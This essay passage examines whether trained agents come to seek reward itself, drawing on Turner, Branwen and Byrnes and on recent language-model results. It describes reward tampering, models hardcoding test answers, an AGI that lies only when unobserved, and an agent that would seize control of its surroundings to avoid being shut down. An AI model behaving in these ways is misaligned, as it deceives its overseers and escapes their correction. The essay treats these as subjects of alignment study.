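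### Whether a capable agent would seek reward itself

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reinforcement learning will probably not produce agents that mainly want reward. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward without the finished task over the finished task without reward. His argument runs as follows:

1. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action.
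2. A robot that puts trash in a can is mostly processing information about trash, so training strengthens its tendency to find and remove trash.
3. When the robot later discovers that a button produces its reward, it has no established motive to press it.
4. It may even avoid the button, because pressing it would train the robot to care about the button instead of the trash.

Turner also rejects the argument that selecting agents for high reward during training must produce reward optimizers. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people don't make that their main aim. Proofs that some algorithms converge on the most rewarding policy don't establish this either, because they assume that the agent explores everything. Turner points out that if those proofs applied to people, learning would make everyone travel across the world to take the most rewarding drug.

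In 2023 he added a note that the essay addresses model-free methods that adjust a policy directly. He thought its main lessons also applied to agents with world models, but that an agent's design would affect which values it acquired. This qualification matters here because a brain-like AGI would have a world model.

*When is reward ever the optimization target?*, an online forum question, describes a dispute between Turner and the writer Gwern Branwen, who argued that reward is the target of a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Planners such as MuZero are the clearest case, because they search for actions with high predicted reward. If a planner's model included the machinery that delivers reward, the search could find a plan to tamper with it, even if the agent had never tried to do so. A less capable agent might value a video of its reward button, a more capable one might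 value the button itself, and an even more capable one might value the wire behind the button.

But a planner can find this plan only if it predicts that tampering will bring reward. MuZero may have no reward data from situations with a broken wall and a connected wire, so, as in the salt experiment, its past rewards may not show which prediction is right.

Byrnes takes a position between the two. He agrees with Turner that an agent evaluates a plan to tamper using its critic's current values, so it can understand a way to get reward without wanting to use it. But he expects continued learning to shift those values towards whatever the reward function rewards. Once an agent had tried tampering, its critic would change and the agent would want to tamper again, as with an addictive drug.

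The button example shows how much depends on the critic's earlier credit assignment. Suppose the robot foresees two futures. If it keeps working, it will finish 100 tasks and get 100 presses. If it takes control of the button, it will finish no tasks but get 300 presses. Adding up its present values for each event gives:

| Credit for task and button | Keep working | Take the button |
|---|---|---|
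| 10 and 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 5 and 5 | 1,000 | 1,500 |

The robot uses foresight to protect the task in the first row, but foresight leads it to abandon the task in the second. Turner describes an agent like the one in the first row but doesn't show that training will produce that agent, especially if the button is in plain view.

On the philosophical side of the dispute, de Font Reaulx describes two demands on whatever plays the role of reward in people. It should be simple enough to correspond to innate signals that update the brain, but it should also be what a person ultimately tries to achieve. Turner answers that reward only has to meet the first.

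An agent that wanted only to stimulate its own reward signal could still do harm. It could foresee that people would respond by shutting it down and repairing the fault, so it would have a reason to take control of its surroundings first.

### Human preferences as the values of a critic

We can test these ideas against human motives. In their strongest version, all human preferences, even those for abstract things such as freedom, are a critic's estimates. Read Montague, one of the theorists behind the 1997 account of dopamine, argued in a 2006 book that people can treat almost any idea as a source of reward.

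Some evidence supports this. In 2009 Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka reported that dopamine neurons in monkeys responded to the prospect of learning early how much water the monkeys would get, even though knowing did not change the amount. Brain scans also show that money and social approval activate overlapping parts of the human striatum. But neither result shows that a dopamine-trained critic stores a person's belief in freedom.

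Three objections stand out:

- **Heroin.** A person's reward circuits would respond strongly to heroin, but most people don't want it. This is a good objection to equating preferences with the reward function. It is weaker against the critic account, because a critic that has never experienced heroin need not rate it highly. The actor may also store part of the preference as a habit of avoiding drugs.
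- **Daydreams.** If the idea of freedom is enough to produce reward, a person could sit and think about freedom all day. Supporters reply that the critic learns to distinguish fantasies from workable plans, because someone who only daydreams about food stays hungry. They have not worked out exactly how it does so.
- **Shifting scales.** An animal's dopamine response to four food pellets is smaller if it has recently received ten. If human values are scaled in the same way, people don't maximise one fixed quantity, and what they prefer depends partly on their history.

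Habits and reflexes also limit this account, since some actions happen before the critic evaluates them. If the account is even roughly right, however, programmers could read an AGI's motives from the critic and might be able to edit them there. They would still have to find the right concept in the world model, choose a value for it and prevent later learning from changing that value.

### Why rewards can produce kind people

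A sensible upbringing might not make a brain-like AGI kind, even though many people grow up to be kind and the brain's reward function contains nothing as sophisticated as a moral theory.

Byrnes replies that people start with innate social drives that an AGI would lack unless programmers supplied them. He points out that with a reward function that always returned zero, MuZero would produce random outputs forever and never begin to fight for justice. Researchers have also found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting, aggression and other social behaviour. Some people run companies or do science while feeling very little compassion, so intelligence doesn't seem to produce compassion by itself.

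The zero-reward example shows that motives need some source, but not that compassion needs a dedicated drive, because an agent might learn to cooperate in pursuit of other rewards. Byrnes further argues that kindness learned this way would fail when it no longer led to those rewards.

Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on outward behaviour and the state of the world, not on the agent's thoughts. Suppose such a function gives an AGI a reward of 5 for a successful lie and −20 for a lie its programmers detect. If they detect half its lies, lying brings an average reward of −7.5 and the AGI learns to avoid it. But if the AGI can tell when nobody is checking, lying at those times brings 5 every time, so it learns to be honest only under supervision. Byrnes argues in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) that all behaviorist reward functions eventually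 have this kind of result.

He thinks compassion works differently in people because thoughts can trigger it. He says he would refuse to destroy a planet of distant, happy aliens to get his spouse a bubble tea, even if nobody would ever know, because the thought of the aliens' suffering would immediately be unpleasant.

His explanation begins with innate detectors for faces, voices and human touch. While another person is present, these detectors train a predictor to recognise signs of people in the brain's own thoughts. When nobody is present, the predictor keeps responding but stops learning. If it kept learning, compassion for absent people would fade, much as a TD learner's negative value for the salt lever would fade if no salt followed.

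Byrnes calls this account a sketch, and the evidence for it is much weaker than for the basic dopamine results. The rodent experiments are good evidence that innate circuits influence social behaviour, but they don't show that compassion for strangers depends on a predictor with this kind of pause. Making rewards depend on thoughts also isn't enough to align an AGI's motives with its designers' intentions. A curiosity drive's rewards depend on thoughts too, and Byrnes thinks such a drive would make alignment harder.

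Another hopeful argument, which Byrnes rejects, is that children absorb kindness from their culture without needing a reward for it. He answers that children choose whom to imitate, and that wanting to be like someone they admire is itself a social drive. He adds that people in every culture know they could be cruel or dishonest, so kindness can't simply be a habit they follow because they haven't imagined an alternative. Even if he is right, upbringing still matters, because the people around a child determine much of what she learns from the things her social drives make rewarding.

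### What trained agents have pursued so far

Specification gaming is common in simple trained systems. *The technical alignment problem* describes a program that learned to play *Tetris* and avoided losing by pausing the game forever. Such cases show that optimisation can exploit a badly chosen objective. They are weaker evidence about motives, because the program didn't need to understand its reward or plan to keep it.

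The recent evidence comes mostly from language models, which first learn to predict text and then often undergo reinforcement learning. In 2025, some of these models cheated on programming tasks by writing the expected test answers directly into their code. Many people took this as evidence against Turner's essay. He replied that a model that exploits a weak test is not necessarily trying to increase its reward signal for its own sake.

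A 2024 experiment by the AI company Anthropic came closer to testing that. Researchers trained a version of Anthropic's model Claude on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious forms of cheating, then gave it a chance to rewrite its own reward function. The model did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. Turner counts this in favour of his view. The result shows that this training rarely led to tampering, but a system can seek reward without tampering, so we still don't know what the model was trying to achieve in the other trials.

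A model's written explanations of its reasons are also ambiguous. "This will get a high reward" might express a final goal, a step towards another goal, or just a phrase learned from text about AI. Turner proposes a stricter test that gives a system a clear choice between getting more reward without doing the task and finishing the task without getting more reward. He would change his mind if a system chose reward more than 70% of the time across varied tasks and tried to influence the reward signal itself, without being told or specially trained to seek reward.

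He now considers direct reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. Language models already have a concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about it from the start. Their training data also includes many stories in which clever AI systems pursue reward, and they might imitate those systems. Neither reason would apply in the same way to a brain-like AGI that began with no knowledge of language.

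Byrnes doubts that results from language models, good or bad, say much about brain-like AGI. He argues that these models get most of their abilities from imitating human text, which gives them many human patterns of behaviour without a human reward function. A brain-like AGI would instead act on what its critic had learned to value. In his *Self-dialogue: Do behaviorist rewards make scheming AGIs?*, an imaginary optimist mentions an experiment in which a language model seemed to be trying to stay harmless instead of scoring well on a future reward function. An imaginary pessimist disputes this interpretation but admits that rewards based only on behaviour have always seemed less obviously doomed for language models than for brain-like AGI.

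The two kinds of system could become more alike. Byrnes thinks his argument about behaviorist rewards would apply equally to future language models if their competence came overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning. Present-day results are therefore more informative about weak objectives, which any optimiser may exploit, than about how motives develop in an agent that starts without human text and keeps learning throughout its life.

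### If AGI does not work like a brain

Many AI developers expect to reach AGI by extending language models, in which case a brain-like design might never be needed. Byrnes disagrees, and wrote in his January 2026 revision that language models were far from able to found a company and grow it over several years without human help. He guessed that superintelligent brain-like AGI was 5 to 25 years away, though he allowed that it could come earlier or later. Language models have improved since then, and such a wide range gives little basis for predicting which method will reach AGI first.

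The brain may also be a poorer guide to an AGI's motives than Byrnes assumes. He thinks the cortex learns from scratch, but evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker argue that it contains specialised innate machinery. If they are right, copying its learning algorithms and adding a reward function would leave out part of what shapes human motives.

Others object that intelligence depends on having a body and living in a society. Byrnes replies that programmers could give an AGI a virtual or robotic body if it needed one, and that many AGIs could cooperate as people do. This reply is more about an AGI's abilities than its motives. A different body or society would give the critic different experiences to learn from, which could lead to different motives even with the same reward function.

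The four predictions don't all depend on resemblance to the brain. A system with long-term aims and good foresight could have reasons to gather resources whether or not it had a critic. The prediction that motives will shift assumes the system keeps learning after release, so it would not apply in the same form if developers froze the system's weights. The button example applies to any learner that divides credit between events that always occur together.
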